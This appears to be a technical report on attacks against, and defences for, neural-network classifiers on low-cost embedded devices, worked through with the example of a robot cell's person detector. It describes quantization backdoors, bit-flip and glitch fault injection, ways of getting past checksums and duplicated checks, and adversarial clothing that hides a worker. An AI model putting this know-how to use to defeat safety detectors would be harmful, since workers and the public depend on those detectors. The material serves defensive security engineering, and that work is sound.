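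Integer arithmetic also doesn't fix a flawed network. A network with a quantization backdoor produces the attacker's answer as repeatably as it produces correct ones. Verification is still slow, too. Jia and Rinard limited their experiment to 32 pictures per dataset because the verifier took so long, even though their networks had only four layers.

### Testing the program that ships

To find out whether a desktop result holds on the device, testers would have to repeat the test on the target chip, using the compiled program that ships. They would give both versions the same pictures and compare the answers one by one, because two versions with nearly equal accuracy can disagree on hundreds of pictures.

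Rane offers a quick first check. Before conversion, the developer picks the 200 training pictures with the smallest margins, and afterwards checks whether the converted network labels any of them differently. This check flagged all 40 image-network versions that changed at least 0.5% of answers on the full test set, and none of the exact conversions. For the robot cell, the developer should make sure the 200 include enough pictures of people the network barely detects.

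Testers also need to check every step of the conversion. In *PanoDent-KD* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, the final conversion on a Jetson passed its agreement checks, but two comparisons earlier in the process failed. The researchers therefore could not show that the device matched the desktop. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra had to discard some runs because the software accepted their choice of library and then used a different one without warning.

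Testing on ordinary pictures is not enough to support a security claim, so the tests should also include attacks that search for adversarial examples by querying the device itself. *AERIAL* is an early test of whether this changes the result. Under projected gradient descent, the accuracy of its two networks on the Jetson differed from their accuracy in the 8-bit simulation by only 0.19 and 0.54 percentage points. This supports testing on a faithful simulation, but the attacks did not try to exploit differences between the simulation and the device.

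A decisive experiment would give attackers the binary and the target chip for several products, and ask them to find inputs that the device gets wrong and the desktop version gets right. A second group would supply networks with hidden device-dependent behaviour, and inspectors would try to detect it using only the desktop version. Testers would also use a verifier that models the binary's exact integer operations to try to prove which inputs are safe, then check the results on the chip. If the attackers found only borderline inputs and the inspectors caught the planted networks, designers could rely on desktop tests and allow for the small difference. Otherwise, a desktop proof or robustness score would be weak evidence of the product's security, and each new compiler, driver or calibration set would need a new test on the device.

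## Can a small device detect or withstand the errors an attacker causes?

Tests of the shipped program show how the device behaved during testing. Afterwards, someone may alter the weights, disturb the chip or walk past the camera in unusual clothing. Any defence against the resulting errors has to run on the device, with little memory and perhaps 100 milliseconds per frame.

### Checking the model before it runs

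To produce a signed model, the manufacturer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the program and weights, and signs it with a secret key. When the device starts, code that nobody can change recomputes the hash and checks the signature, a process called secure boot. If even one weight has changed, the hash changes too and the device does not start. The check takes time only at start-up.

Secure boot stops an attacker who replaces the model file, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor planted before the manufacturer signed the file. Inspection may not find the backdoor either. One backdoor detector, which Hommes and colleagues adapted to their attack LATCH, found the backdoor almost every time but also rejected nearly every ordinary input.

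A start-up check also misses later changes, such as the lasting faults that magnetic pulses caused in an idle accelerator. And an attacker can disturb the check itself. The conference talk *TrustZone-M(eh)* showed how to break a microcontroller's reference secure bootloader with about $5 of equipment.

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) extended the protection to the inference itself in *VECODI*. They used TrustZone-M, a feature that divides some Arm microcontrollers into a protected part and an ordinary part. Their 76 KB network was too big for the 64 KB of protected memory, so they ran it in ordinary memory, which a small protected program locked during each inference. The protected program then signed a proof that the right code had run the right model on data taken directly from the sensor.

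The locking added 0.83 ms to an inference of 1,161 ms, and setting up a session took 77 ms. Signing a proof took another 230 ms, which is acceptable for a gate that decides once per visitor but too slow for a detector that handles ten frames per second. VECODI can also limit the number of inferences, to hinder attackers who train an imitation on the device's answers. But a detector running continuously at that rate would process 50,000 frames, the number Huckelberry and colleagues needed, in 83 minutes. The design assumes secure boot and does not address fault injection.

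### Checking the model while it runs

Error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit per word and detects two, but it needs 22% more memory. It works well against radiation, which rarely flips several bits in one word. An attacker who flips three or more bits in a word may get past it, and Abumandour and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer flips on memory chips with error correction.

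Some schemes store the check bits inside the weights, which avoids using extra memory. *SANAI* (2026) also uses a key to control the repair, but it presents the scheme as fault tolerance and claims no cryptographic guarantee. Another such scheme leaves the 32-bit biases unprotected, according to Abumandour and colleagues.

Reloading the weights from a clean copy also removes flipped bits. Reloading constantly takes time and energy, but flips accumulate if the device never reloads. In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) looked for a compromise by flipping random weight bits on a microcontroller, one after another, until a small satellite-image classifier changed an answer. The layers nearest the input were the most vulnerable, so a designer could reload those more often than the rest, though the researchers have not yet measured how much time and energy this would save.

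Guimarães and colleagues report that networks that packed two 4-bit weights into each byte tolerated fewer flips than networks that gave each weight its own byte, where some flips landed in unused bits. Low-order bits caused most of the wrong answers, while flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights tended to crash the program. This is surprising, since flipping the sign bit changes a weight the most. Designers should therefore test their own program before they protect only the high-order bits.

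A device can check its model for errors by computing a checksum, a short number derived from all the stored parameters, and comparing it with the expected value. If a 100 MHz chip averages one clock cycle per byte, checking a 250 KB model takes 2.5 ms.

A checksum that only adds up the weights can't detect a change in their order. The toy neuron's stored weights, 40, 100 and −10, add up to 130. If an attacker rearranges them as −10, 40 and 100, the sum is still 130, but the neuron passes on 25 instead of 8. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) describes the same weakness in a more sophisticated scheme, which combines authentication codes without regard to order and so accepts shuffled blocks of weights. A secure check has to include each block's position. It also has to use a secret key, because otherwise an attacker who can write to memory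 could replace the expected value too. On a device without an encryption circuit, a keyed check takes much longer than a simple checksum.

Encrypting the weights doesn't replace this check. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design that encrypts weights on their way to an accelerator, but acknowledges that someone who can write to the memory could flip encrypted bits and change the decrypted weights without being detected.

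The checksum must also cover every parameter. Abumandour and colleagues list defences that check only the layers or high-order bits an attacker would find by gradient search, or that place decoy weights to mislead such a search. Their attack, CoarseHammer, gets around these defences because it targets the biases and can use a flip in any bit. Covering the biases takes little memory. In DS-CNN, the small speech network, they occupy only about 2.4 KB, so even two spare copies would need less than 5 KB.

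A checksum of stored weights cannot detect a fault that occurs while the processor reads them. Dumont and colleagues used a laser to change bits on their way from flash, so the stored copy would have passed a checksum. *SILK* (2026) solves this problem for language-model accelerators by checking data as it arrives and holding back results until the check is complete, but it requires dedicated circuits.

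On some closed accelerators, a checksum isn't possible. Kučerák and colleagues found no way to read the loaded weights back from the Neural Compute Stick. *Michscan* (2025) measures the chip's power use from outside, so it doesn't need to read the weights. In a demonstration on a microcontroller, a poisoned image classifier produced a different power pattern from the original. A product would need extra measuring equipment to use this method.

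### Limits on activation values

A defence called Ranger targets the enormous numbers that faults produce in floating-point networks. It records the largest value that each activation layer produces on ordinary data and later caps the layer's outputs at that value, which needs only one comparison per output.

An 8-bit network already limits each layer's output, because the output must fit into eight bits. In 91% of the activation layers that Abumandour and colleagues examined, Ranger's limits were the same as the existing ones. Adding Ranger therefore didn't change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six image and speech networks. Stricter limits for each channel reduced the rate from 89.8% to 66.5% on ResNet50 but left it at 96.8% or higher on the other five.

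The toy neuron shows why the stricter limits help so little. A flipped bias bit can hold the neuron's output at 6.35. If the neuron never exceeds 2.0 in normal use, a limit of 2.0 reduces the error, but the output is still stuck at one value and carries no information about the picture.

### Reference images with known answers

The device can regularly classify a stored picture whose correct answer is known. Kučerák and colleagues recommend this for accelerators whose weights can't be read back. If the answer is wrong, the host reloads the model.

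One picture isn't enough, because a detector stuck on "person" would still label a reference picture of a person correctly. The robot cell needs at least one picture for each class. Comparing the logits catches more than comparing the labels, and with integer arithmetic the device can require an exact match. In the earlier example of a one-bit backdoor, the flip changed the "vehicle" logit on ordinary frames from 3.80 to 3.92. The label stayed the same, but an exact comparison would reveal the flip. (In an 8-bit network, rounding might hide such a small change.)

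If an inference takes 30 ms, running one reference picture per second takes 3% of the processor's time. A worker could walk 1.6 metres before the device detects a fault, or farther if exposing the fault takes several pictures. The method also misses faults that affect only one frame, like those in LATCH, unless that frame is a reference picture. It can't detect an altered object in front of the camera either.

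### Repeating the calculation

Running the network twice and comparing the answers reveals most brief faults. A third run allows a majority vote. *SNIFF* (2020), a study of how attackers can use faults to extract a network's weights, compares the costs of several defences against skipped instructions:

| Defence | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the calculation N times | N times the time | The same fault in every run |
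| Build N copies of the circuit | N times the chip area | The same fault in every copy |
| Replace operations with coded lookup tables | 75% more time and 65 KB for each type of operation | Two or more skipped instructions in a row |
| Build a sensor for voltage disturbances into the chip | 1.1% more chip area | 3% of laser shots and no magnetic pulses, in the most recent tests |

The lookup tables would take up much of a small chip's memory. The sensor looks like the best trade-off, but a product developer can't add one to a finished chip. *TinyML Security* (2024) concludes that developers can do little against fault injection except choose a robust microcontroller.

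Hommes and colleagues tried repeating smaller steps of the computation in a way that makes it harder to cause the same fault twice. The program adds a random number to a value and subtracts it again, then does the same with a different random number and checks that the two results agree. The researchers protected the routine that copies the input picture and fired 500 magnetic pulses at it. The check raised an alarm for 21.4% of the pulses, and no single fault went undetected.

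Two well-timed faults could still defeat the check. They would have to come within 400 nanoseconds of each other, and the researchers' pulse generator needed at least 800 to recover. But the researchers point out that another commercial generator can fire again after 10 nanoseconds.

The same idea works for multiplication. To compute 50 × 40, the program can pick a random number, such as 7, and compute 57 × 40 − 7 × 40, then repeat this with another random number. But protecting the fast multiply-and-accumulate instruction this way takes ten instructions instead of one. A detector that needs 30 ms per frame would take about 300 ms, which is too slow for ten frames per second.

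No form of repetition helps if the stored weights are already wrong or the picture fools the network, because every run gives the same wrong answer.

### A different model or sensor

Two different networks are less likely to fail in the same way. In DeepDyve, a smaller network checks the main one, and if they disagree, the device runs the main network again. Abumandour and colleagues tested this with a checker half the size of the main model. In normal use, DeepDyve flagged 9% of inputs. They also flipped 20 bits in each network, since an attacker who knows about the checker can attack it too. DeepDyve then flagged more than 96% of inputs, but it couldn't restore the right answers because the second run used the same corrupted main network.

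DeepDyve is therefore poor at correcting such an attack but good at detecting it. At ten frames per second, an alarm on every disagreement would go off almost once a second even without an attack. If the device waited for nine disagreements in ten frames, it would detect the attack within one second about 94% of the time. If disagreements were independent, false alarms would occur in only a few of every billion ten-frame windows, but they would be more common in practice because consecutive frames look alike.

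A second network that uses the same camera may make the same mistakes as the first. Altered pictures often fool several models, and a worker behind a stack of boxes is hidden from both networks. A different kind of sensor is less likely to fail in the same way. In the robot cell, a simple distance sensor would detect that something is within reach of the arm, whatever coat the person is wearing. But it can't tell a person from a vehicle, so the controller would have to slow or stop the arm for both. The factory would lose some of the output that the camera was supposed to save.

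### Protecting the final decision

Softmax, the last step of an inference, is short, so extra checks there add little computation. *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a defense against clock glitches that end softmax early. On a microcontroller, such glitches reduced a digit classifier's accuracy from 97.74% to 9.77%. The protected version checks that each loop ran once for every class and that the probabilities add up to one.

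The second check works only if the program recalculates the exponentials. Suppose the classes in the robot cell are empty floor, vehicle and person, in that order, with logits 0.6, 3.8 and 9.0, and a glitch ends the first loop after "empty floor". The stored values for the other two classes are then zero, and the probabilities come out as 1, 0 and 0. These add up to one, so the check misses the error. If the program recalculates all three exponentials and divides them by the incomplete sum, it gets 1, 24.5 and 4,447. The total is far from one, so the device stops.

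With these checks, the device detected every glitch in the experiment and shut down. *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to networks with two classes and aimed to add negligible computation. However, the checks protect only the final function, and a fault in an earlier layer produces valid probabilities for the wrong class.

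An attacker who knows about a check can try to skip it too. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) proves that a software defence works, but only against an attacker who skips one instruction. In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) attacked microcontrollers with built-in protection against glitches. These chips keep security settings in duplicate registers, as slides by Saß and colleagues show, so a single glitch isn't enough, and the researchers used several coordinated ones. According to TU Darmstadt (2023), they reached the protected memory in half a day on average, including the search for the right glitch settings.

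An attacker could plausibly defeat duplicated computation in half a day, even if each glitch rarely works. If each glitch succeeds 1% of the time and the two are independent, both succeed in one attempt out of 10,000 on average. At one attempt per second, that takes an average of 2.8 hours. Duplication therefore slows an attacker, but it offers strong protection only if the device limits the number of attempts.

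### Which defence covers which error

The table compares the defences against the four sources of wrong answers. It also includes adversarial training.

| Defence | Ordinary error | Rounding difference | Accidental fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model and secure boot | No | No | Damage to the stored file before start-up | Replaced or edited model files |
| Error-correcting memory | No | No | One or two flipped bits per word | Isolated bit flips |
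| Keyed checksum at run time | No | No | Lasting changes to the parameters it covers | Lasting changes to the parameters it covers |
| Limits on activation values | No | No | Huge values in floating-point networks | Little effect in 8-bit networks |
| Reference images | No | Differences that show up on those images | Lasting faults | Lasting faults |
| Repeated inference | No | No | Brief faults | Brief faults, unless repeated in every run |
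| Different model | Some | Some | Faults in one model, and many that damage both | The same faults, and some altered pictures |
| Different kind of sensor | Many | Yes | Yes, if its electronics are separate | Altered pictures and faults in the camera system |
| Checks on the final decision | No | No | Skipped steps in the decision code | A single skipped step there |
| Adversarial training | May increase it | Not designed for it | No | Small changes to pictures |

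If someone puts a printed pattern on a street sign to make a network misread it, a checksum of the network's weights won't detect the attack, because the weights are unchanged. A network trained to resist that pattern can still fail if someone flips a bit in its biases. Running the network a second time to check its answer would not reveal the flipped bit, because both runs would give the same wrong answer.

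A cheap device can combine several of these defences. Suppose the robot cell's detector needs 30 ms per inference and has 100 ms per frame. Running it twice takes 60 ms, and a simple checksum takes 2.5 ms. In one frame per second, the detector also runs on a reference picture, which takes another 30 ms. The total is at most about 93 ms, but the processor does more than twice as much work, which matters on a battery. This combination still doesn't protect against altered pictures, and a second sensor might cost more than the microcontroller.

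### What to do after an alarm

A robot arm can usually stop. If the detector hangs, a watchdog timer detects the missing output, and the controller cuts power to the arm. The controller can then reload the model, check it with reference images and prompt a person to restart the machine.

A drone in flight can't switch off its motors, so it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the suspect network, such as holding its position with other sensors or landing. But if a drone that follows people lands at every alarm, anyone who can trigger the alarm can capture it. Stopping a car in a fast lane creates a new danger, so the car may have to continue slowly until it finds a safe place to stop.

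Even where a device can safely stop, an attacker can exploit the stops. In Kučerák and colleagues' tests at sensitive spots, between 32% and 59% of the pulses either hung the accelerator or made its accuracy collapse. If a device detected every such fault and stopped each time, someone with a coil could halt production with two or three pulses. A factory that loses an hour to every false alarm might eventually switch the detector off, leaving later attacks undetected.

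A lockout, which keeps the machine stopped until someone inspects it, limits how often an attacker can try. Let s be the chance that a pulse causes an undetected dangerous fault and d the chance that it causes an alarm. If the device locks after k alarms, the attacker's chance of succeeding first is

1 − (d/(s + d))ᵏ

In the test of the protected copying routine, d was 21.4%. No fault got through in 500 pulses, but s could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who can fire 1,000 pulses would almost certainly succeed without a lockout. A lockout after three alarms reduces the chance to 8%, and a lockout after the first alarm reduces it to 2.7%. But locking out after the first alarm also lets an attacker shut the machine down with about five pulses on average. The right number of alarms to allow depends on whether an attacker is more likely to want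 an injury or an unnecessary stop, and on how quickly someone can inspect the device.

### Can a cheap device hold out?

Most of these results come from tests of one defence against one kind of attack. The glitch-proof softmax stopped the glitches it was built for, but the experiment didn't include a second glitch aimed at its checks. VECODI adds little overhead only if nobody disturbs the chip. We can conclude that a cheap device can detect many faults, but not that it can withstand an attacker who chooses the easiest way around its defences.

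A convincing test would use a complete machine built around a microcontroller that costs a few dollars. The machine would have a keyed checksum, reference images, repeated inference, protected decision code and a lockout. The attackers would get the source code and several units to practise on. They could alter objects in the scene, disturb the chip or do both. The testers would count dangerous movements before a lockout and record the added cost, delay and energy. They would also run the machine normally for several months to count false alarms.

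About 3,000 attack attempts without a dangerous movement would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 succeeds. If several designs achieved that at normal speed and with few false alarms, low-cost devices could be defended against attackers with those skills and tools. If attackers kept succeeding by adding one more glitch or changing their clothes, designers would need a more resistant chip or a separate sensor that can stop the machine without relying on the neural network.

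## How a designer can tell which wrong classifications are security problems

A cheap device can't run every defence, so a designer has to decide which errors to defend against. The error rate is a poor guide because it counts every wrong frame equally. The following method sorts wrong classifications by what they make the machine do and who could cause them.

1. List every action that depends on a label. Include what the machine does if the answer is late or missing, and what people do in response, such as switching off a detector that raises too many alarms.
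2. For each wrong label, write down whom it would harm and who would gain from it.
3. Ask whether anyone who would gain could cause the error, and through which point of access: the scene, the memory, the running chip or the supply chain.
4. If someone can choose the error, replace the average error rate with an attack success rate. People who are trying to make the whole machine fail should measure it.
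5. Follow the error from the label to the action and count the independent barriers on the way. A barrier is independent only if it still works after whatever caused the error.
6. Remove the machine's dependence on the label, add a barrier, or accept the risk and record the reasons.

A wrong classification is a security problem if someone would gain from the resulting action, could realistically get the access needed to cause it, and would face too few barriers. If nobody can deliberately cause the error, it is a reliability problem. If the error doesn't change any action, the designer can ignore it.

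Late outputs also belong on the list because an attacker can cause them. The survey of vehicle attacks by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues includes SlowTrack, an attack that slows a car's perception software by making it process fake objects. SlowTrack caused crashes with a 95% success rate.

A list of motives helps with the second step. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes one from EVITA, a vehicle security project. The motives include harming a driver, earning money, gaining a reputation as a hacker, damaging a manufacturer's name, mass terrorism, and personal advantage, such as turning every traffic light green for oneself. In a factory, personal advantage may be the most important motive.

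### The robot cell, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. As in the earlier calculations, workers enter the cell twice an hour, the detector handles ten frames per second, and the controller stops the arm if any of three frames shows a person. The cell runs 4,000 hours a year, so workers enter it 8,000 times. The designer allows 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 1, or 0.04 a year.

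The detector's labels lead to these actions:

| What is there | Wrong label | What the arm does | Who is harmed | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Vehicle or empty floor | Keeps moving | The worker | A worker who doesn't want to stop the arm, or someone who wants to hurt a colleague |
| Vehicle or empty floor | Person | Stops | The factory | Someone who wants to halt production |
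| Vehicle | Empty floor, or the reverse | Keeps moving, as it should | Nobody | Nobody |

Confusing a vehicle with an empty floor changes nothing, so the designer can ignore that error however often it happens. The designer also has to consider the shift leader, who can switch the detector off with a key and decides whether to do so partly by how often the arm stops for no reason.

The designer then films 100,000 frames, a little under three hours, and finds 400 wrong labels. Four causes account for 100 each:

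- The detector missed workers at the dim end of the cell.
- It missed a tester in a jacket with a printed pattern.
- It missed everyone for ten seconds after an engineer deliberately corrupted the model's memory.
- It reported a person in an empty cell for ten seconds while a tester held a cardboard figure up to the fence.

Each cause has an error rate of 0.1%, and together they leave the detector with an accuracy of 99.6%. But they lead to different decisions:

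| Cause | Wrong frames | Who chooses the moment | Consequence if nothing changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor light | 0.1% | Nobody, while the lights are on | 0.4 missed entries a year | Add a lamp and a brightness check |
| Printed jacket | 0.1% | The wearer | 40% of attempts succeed | Add a different kind of sensor |
| Corrupted memory | 0.1% | Nobody, or someone at the open cabinet | Every entry missed until a restart | Add reference pictures and a door switch, accept the rest |
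| Provoked false alarms | 0.1% | Anyone at the fence | 400 unguarded entries a year | Change the response to alarms and restrict the key |

Nobody plans to be missed in poor light, so the designer can treat these misses as a failure rate, as long as the tests cover whole entries. One entry in ten, or 800 a year, takes place at the dim end of the cell. If the detector misses the worker in all three frames in one of every 2,000 dim entries, that makes 0.4 dangerous misses a year, ten times the allowance. A lamp is cheaper than a better detector. If it makes the dim end as easy as the rest of the cell, where the detector misses one entry in a million, the total for all entries falls to 0.008 a year. However, someone who wants to enter unseen can turn the lamp off, so the controller should also check the average brightness of each frame and stop the arm if the picture is too dark.

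The wearer of the jacket decides when to use it. The most likely wearer is probably a worker who wants to clear a jam without losing production time, though someone could also hand the jacket to an unsuspecting colleague. The designer gives testers a copy of the detector and two weeks to prepare. The testers walk towards the arm 50 times, with its motors disconnected, and the controller never orders a stop in 20 of those approaches. The attack success rate is therefore 40%, and the average of 0.1% is not a useful measure of this risk.

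Checking three frames doesn't add independent barriers, because all three show the same jacket. A laser scanner that stops the arm when anything comes within reach is an independent barrier. If the scanner misses one object in 1,000, the jacket works in 0.04% of attempts. A worker could hang the jacket over the scanner, so the scanner also has to stop the arm when something covers it. The designer could instead fence off the arm completely, which makes the cell less convenient but keeps everyone out of the arm's reach whatever label the network outputs.

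Memory corruption can happen with or without an attacker. If a fault leaves the detector stuck on "empty floor" and the factory restarts it once a week, it will miss an average of 77 entries before the restart. If the device checks one reference picture per second, rotating through the three classes, it finds the fault within three seconds. The chance that a worker enters during those three seconds is one in 600.

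That figure holds only for accidents. A saboteur can wait until a colleague is approaching the arm, and a person can walk 4.8 metres in three seconds. The designer therefore adds a switch that stops the arm when someone opens the cabinet. Anyone who can defeat the switch could also bridge the stop relay without corrupting the model, so the designer accepts the remaining risk and records this reason.

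An attacker can use false alarms to get a detector switched off, even though each alarm stops the arm. Suppose each stop halts work for four minutes, and someone at the fence causes ten per shift. The factory loses 40 minutes of every shift, and after a week the shift leader uses the key to switch the detector off. If it is off for 5% of the year's working hours, 400 entries take place with no protection, a thousand times as many as the detector misses in poor light. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list similar attacks on vehicles, in which fake objects made drones freeze and cars brake.

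It is better to change what the alarm does, because a more accurate network would help little against a cardboard figure. The arm could slow down after one detection and stop after a second detection, if it is slow enough by then to stop in time. The controller could save a picture of every alarm so that staff can see the cause. The key could allow only slow movement, and only while someone holds down a button, and it could expire after ten minutes.

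### A door that opens for the wrong face

The dangerous error for a face-matching door lock, as for the camera-controlled gate, is a false acceptance, which opens the door to a stranger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two locks go through the same test of 9,900 attempts by residents and 100 by strangers.

| | Residents refused | Strangers admitted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
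| Lock A | 99 of 9,900 (1%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 99% |
| Lock B | 50 of 9,900 (0.5%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 99% |

Both locks make 100 mistakes and so have the same overall accuracy, but Lock B admits half of the strangers. This has little effect on its accuracy because strangers make up so little of the test. A buyer who compared complaints from residents would choose the worse lock.

The false acceptance rate is also only a starting point, because burglars don't have to behave like the strangers in the test. A burglar who makes ten independent tries at Lock A has a 9.6% chance of getting in. A lockout after three tries reduces that to 3%. A burglar with a photograph of a resident may do much better than 1% per try, so the designer has to measure that attack separately. The designer should also look at what happens after a refusal. If the lock then accepts a four-digit code, a burglar can smear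 the lens so that residents start using the code, then watch them type it.

In the robot cell, the person the detector misses is usually the one in danger, so few people would want to be missed. At the door, a person who causes a false acceptance benefits from it directly. The designer can therefore assume that someone will try to cause one, which makes false acceptance a security problem even if it is rare.

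### Published methods

Car makers have dealt with similar questions for longer, and their standards divide these questions among several analyses. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares how far these standards cover neural networks. The first four rows of the table follow its account.

| Method | Starting point | Relevance to attacks on a neural network |
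|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A function of the vehicle fails | Does not mention neural networks |
| ISO 21448 | A function works as designed, but not well enough | Covers weaknesses of sensors and machine learning, without naming neural networks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | An attacker compromises something of value | Covers lack of robustness, including crafted inputs |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An AI component makes the vehicle unsafe | Recommends robustness tests, redundancy and more varied training data |
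| STPA-Sec | A control action leads to a loss | Treats attackers as one possible cause of the wrong action |

In an ISO 26262 hazard analysis, engineers rate how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure matters, and whether the driver could still prevent an accident. These three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The second rating, called exposure, makes more sense for fog or heavy traffic than for a printed sticker, because an attacker can create the situation instead of waiting for it.

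Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain how engineers carry out a threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434. The engineers identify what is worth protecting, describe how an attacker could compromise it and rate the impact. They then trace the attack paths, rate how feasible each path is based on the effort it takes, and combine the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. None of these steps requires them to measure how often the attack would make the vehicle do the wrong thing.

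Pavlitska and colleagues combine the two analyses for a self-driving car's camera system, basing both on the same system description. In one example, a sticker makes the network see an empty road where there is a vehicle. They rate the impact as high because the car could crash, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close, so the resulting risk is high. They rate manipulating the training images as more feasible.

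The same weakness can matter differently for safety and security. In their combined analysis, Pavlitska and colleagues judge that implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, are a relatively small safety problem but a larger security problem, because an attacker can provoke them. Slow answers also appear in both the safety and security analyses, since an attacker could use flickering lights to delay the network.

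The combined analysis still has two gaps. First, its ratings are expert judgements, and the tests on commercial cars described earlier showed that published attack results can differ greatly from how a product behaves. Second, Pavlitska and colleagues excluded the runtime environment and the delivery of model updates because they judged that weaknesses of neural networks don't affect them directly. An engineer who copied this scope for the robot cell would examine the jacket but could miss the corrupted memory. A conventional threat analysis should cover the memory, but only if the engineers doing it know that a few wrong bits can make the detector miss everyone.

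ISO/PAS 8800 helps designers connect a model's errors to failures of the whole vehicle system. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out that it and ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, both stress this connection.

STPA-Sec, a security version of the hazard analysis System-Theoretic Process Analysis developed at MIT, is the closest to the six steps above. Engineers start from the losses they want to prevent, draw the system's control loops, and look for actions that would be unsafe if they came at the wrong time or not at all. In the robot cell, "keep moving" is unsafe when a person is within reach, regardless of why the detector missed the person. Because the analysis needs no probabilities, it is good at finding dangerous errors but doesn't show which to fix first. Engineers can decide that using the fourth step, which measures attack success on the whole machine.

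### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for sensitive uses such as employment. Their instructions for use must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for instance through redundancy or a fail-safe plan. They must also resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, with measures against poisoned training data, manipulated models and adversarial examples where appropriate.

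*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that robustness in the Act concerns unintentional causes of error, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones. The duties apply to the whole system, not just the model. The provider chooses the accuracy metric, and the paper warns that a model can look more robust under some metrics than others. Lock B, for example, would presumably look better if judged by overall accuracy.

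Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest that the wording is slightly stricter for accidents because providers have less control over attackers. The Act requires providers only to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, because nobody can anticipate every attack.

They propose a test for weaknesses that are specific to AI, which the Act treats separately. A weakness is specific to AI if it would disappear when something other than an AI model did the job. In the robot cell, the jacket would be useless against a laser scanner, so that weakness is specific to AI. The shift leader's key would still work with a scanner, so that weakness is not.

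The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A manufacturer that has put a model of the system on the market by the date that applies can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

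The amendment also removes machines from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

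The robot cell's designer therefore has to look first at the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. Its list of products that need a special conformity procedure includes devices that detect the presence of people. A separate entry covers safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A detector whose weights stay fixed after delivery doesn't obviously evolve, so the entry for person detectors seems the safer fit. The designer should settle this with an assessor early.

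Several of the regulation's requirements match the cases in the robot cell:

- **Corrupted memory.** Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software.
- **Attacks by outsiders.** Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that would create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks call for it.
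- **The jacket.** A worker who wears it to clear a jam is neither malicious nor an outsider. But designers must also consider foreseeable misuse, and protective devices must "not be easy to by-pass".
- **The key.** If a machine has to run with a protective device switched off, it may move dangerously only under reduced risk and while someone operates a control that needs sustained action. A key that simply turns the detector off would not comply.

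The regulation also says that errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations, which is harder to apply to a neural network because every detector sometimes misses a person. A strict reading would seem to rule out any detector whose misses could let the arm hit someone. But under the regulation's general principles, when the state of the art can't meet a requirement, the designer must come as close to it as possible. A second sensor would be a more convincing solution, because a miss by the network alone would no longer create the hazard.

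A draft European standard, prEN 50742, is meant to provide a method for the corruption requirements, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*.

### Can anyone estimate how likely an attack is?

The Machinery Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of an injury. For a worn relay or a dim corner, an engineer can estimate the probability by counting past failures. Critics object that this doesn't work for attacks, because few factories have any record of attempts, and an attempt depends on someone's decision, often made in response to the defences. A newly published tool can also suddenly change how likely an attack is. These critics conclude that any figure for attacks per year is a guess, and that multiplying it by carefully measured failure rates only makes it look more reliable.

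ISO/SAE 21434 avoids the problem by rating effort. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe EVITA's version of the rating, in which an attack scores points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. A total of 0 to 9 points gives a feasibility of 5, the easiest level, and 25 or more gives a feasibility of 1. With invented scores, the robot cell might look like this:

| | Cardboard figure | Printed jacket | Magnetic pulse | Magnetic pulse with published settings |
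|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Inside knowledge | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 8 | 24 | 9 |
| Feasibility | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

An engineer can defend each of these scores without predicting anyone's behaviour. But the last two columns also support the critics. If someone published pulse settings that worked on every unit, the feasibility score would rise from 2 to 5 without any change to the device. A designer who rates effort has to redo the rating whenever new tools appear.

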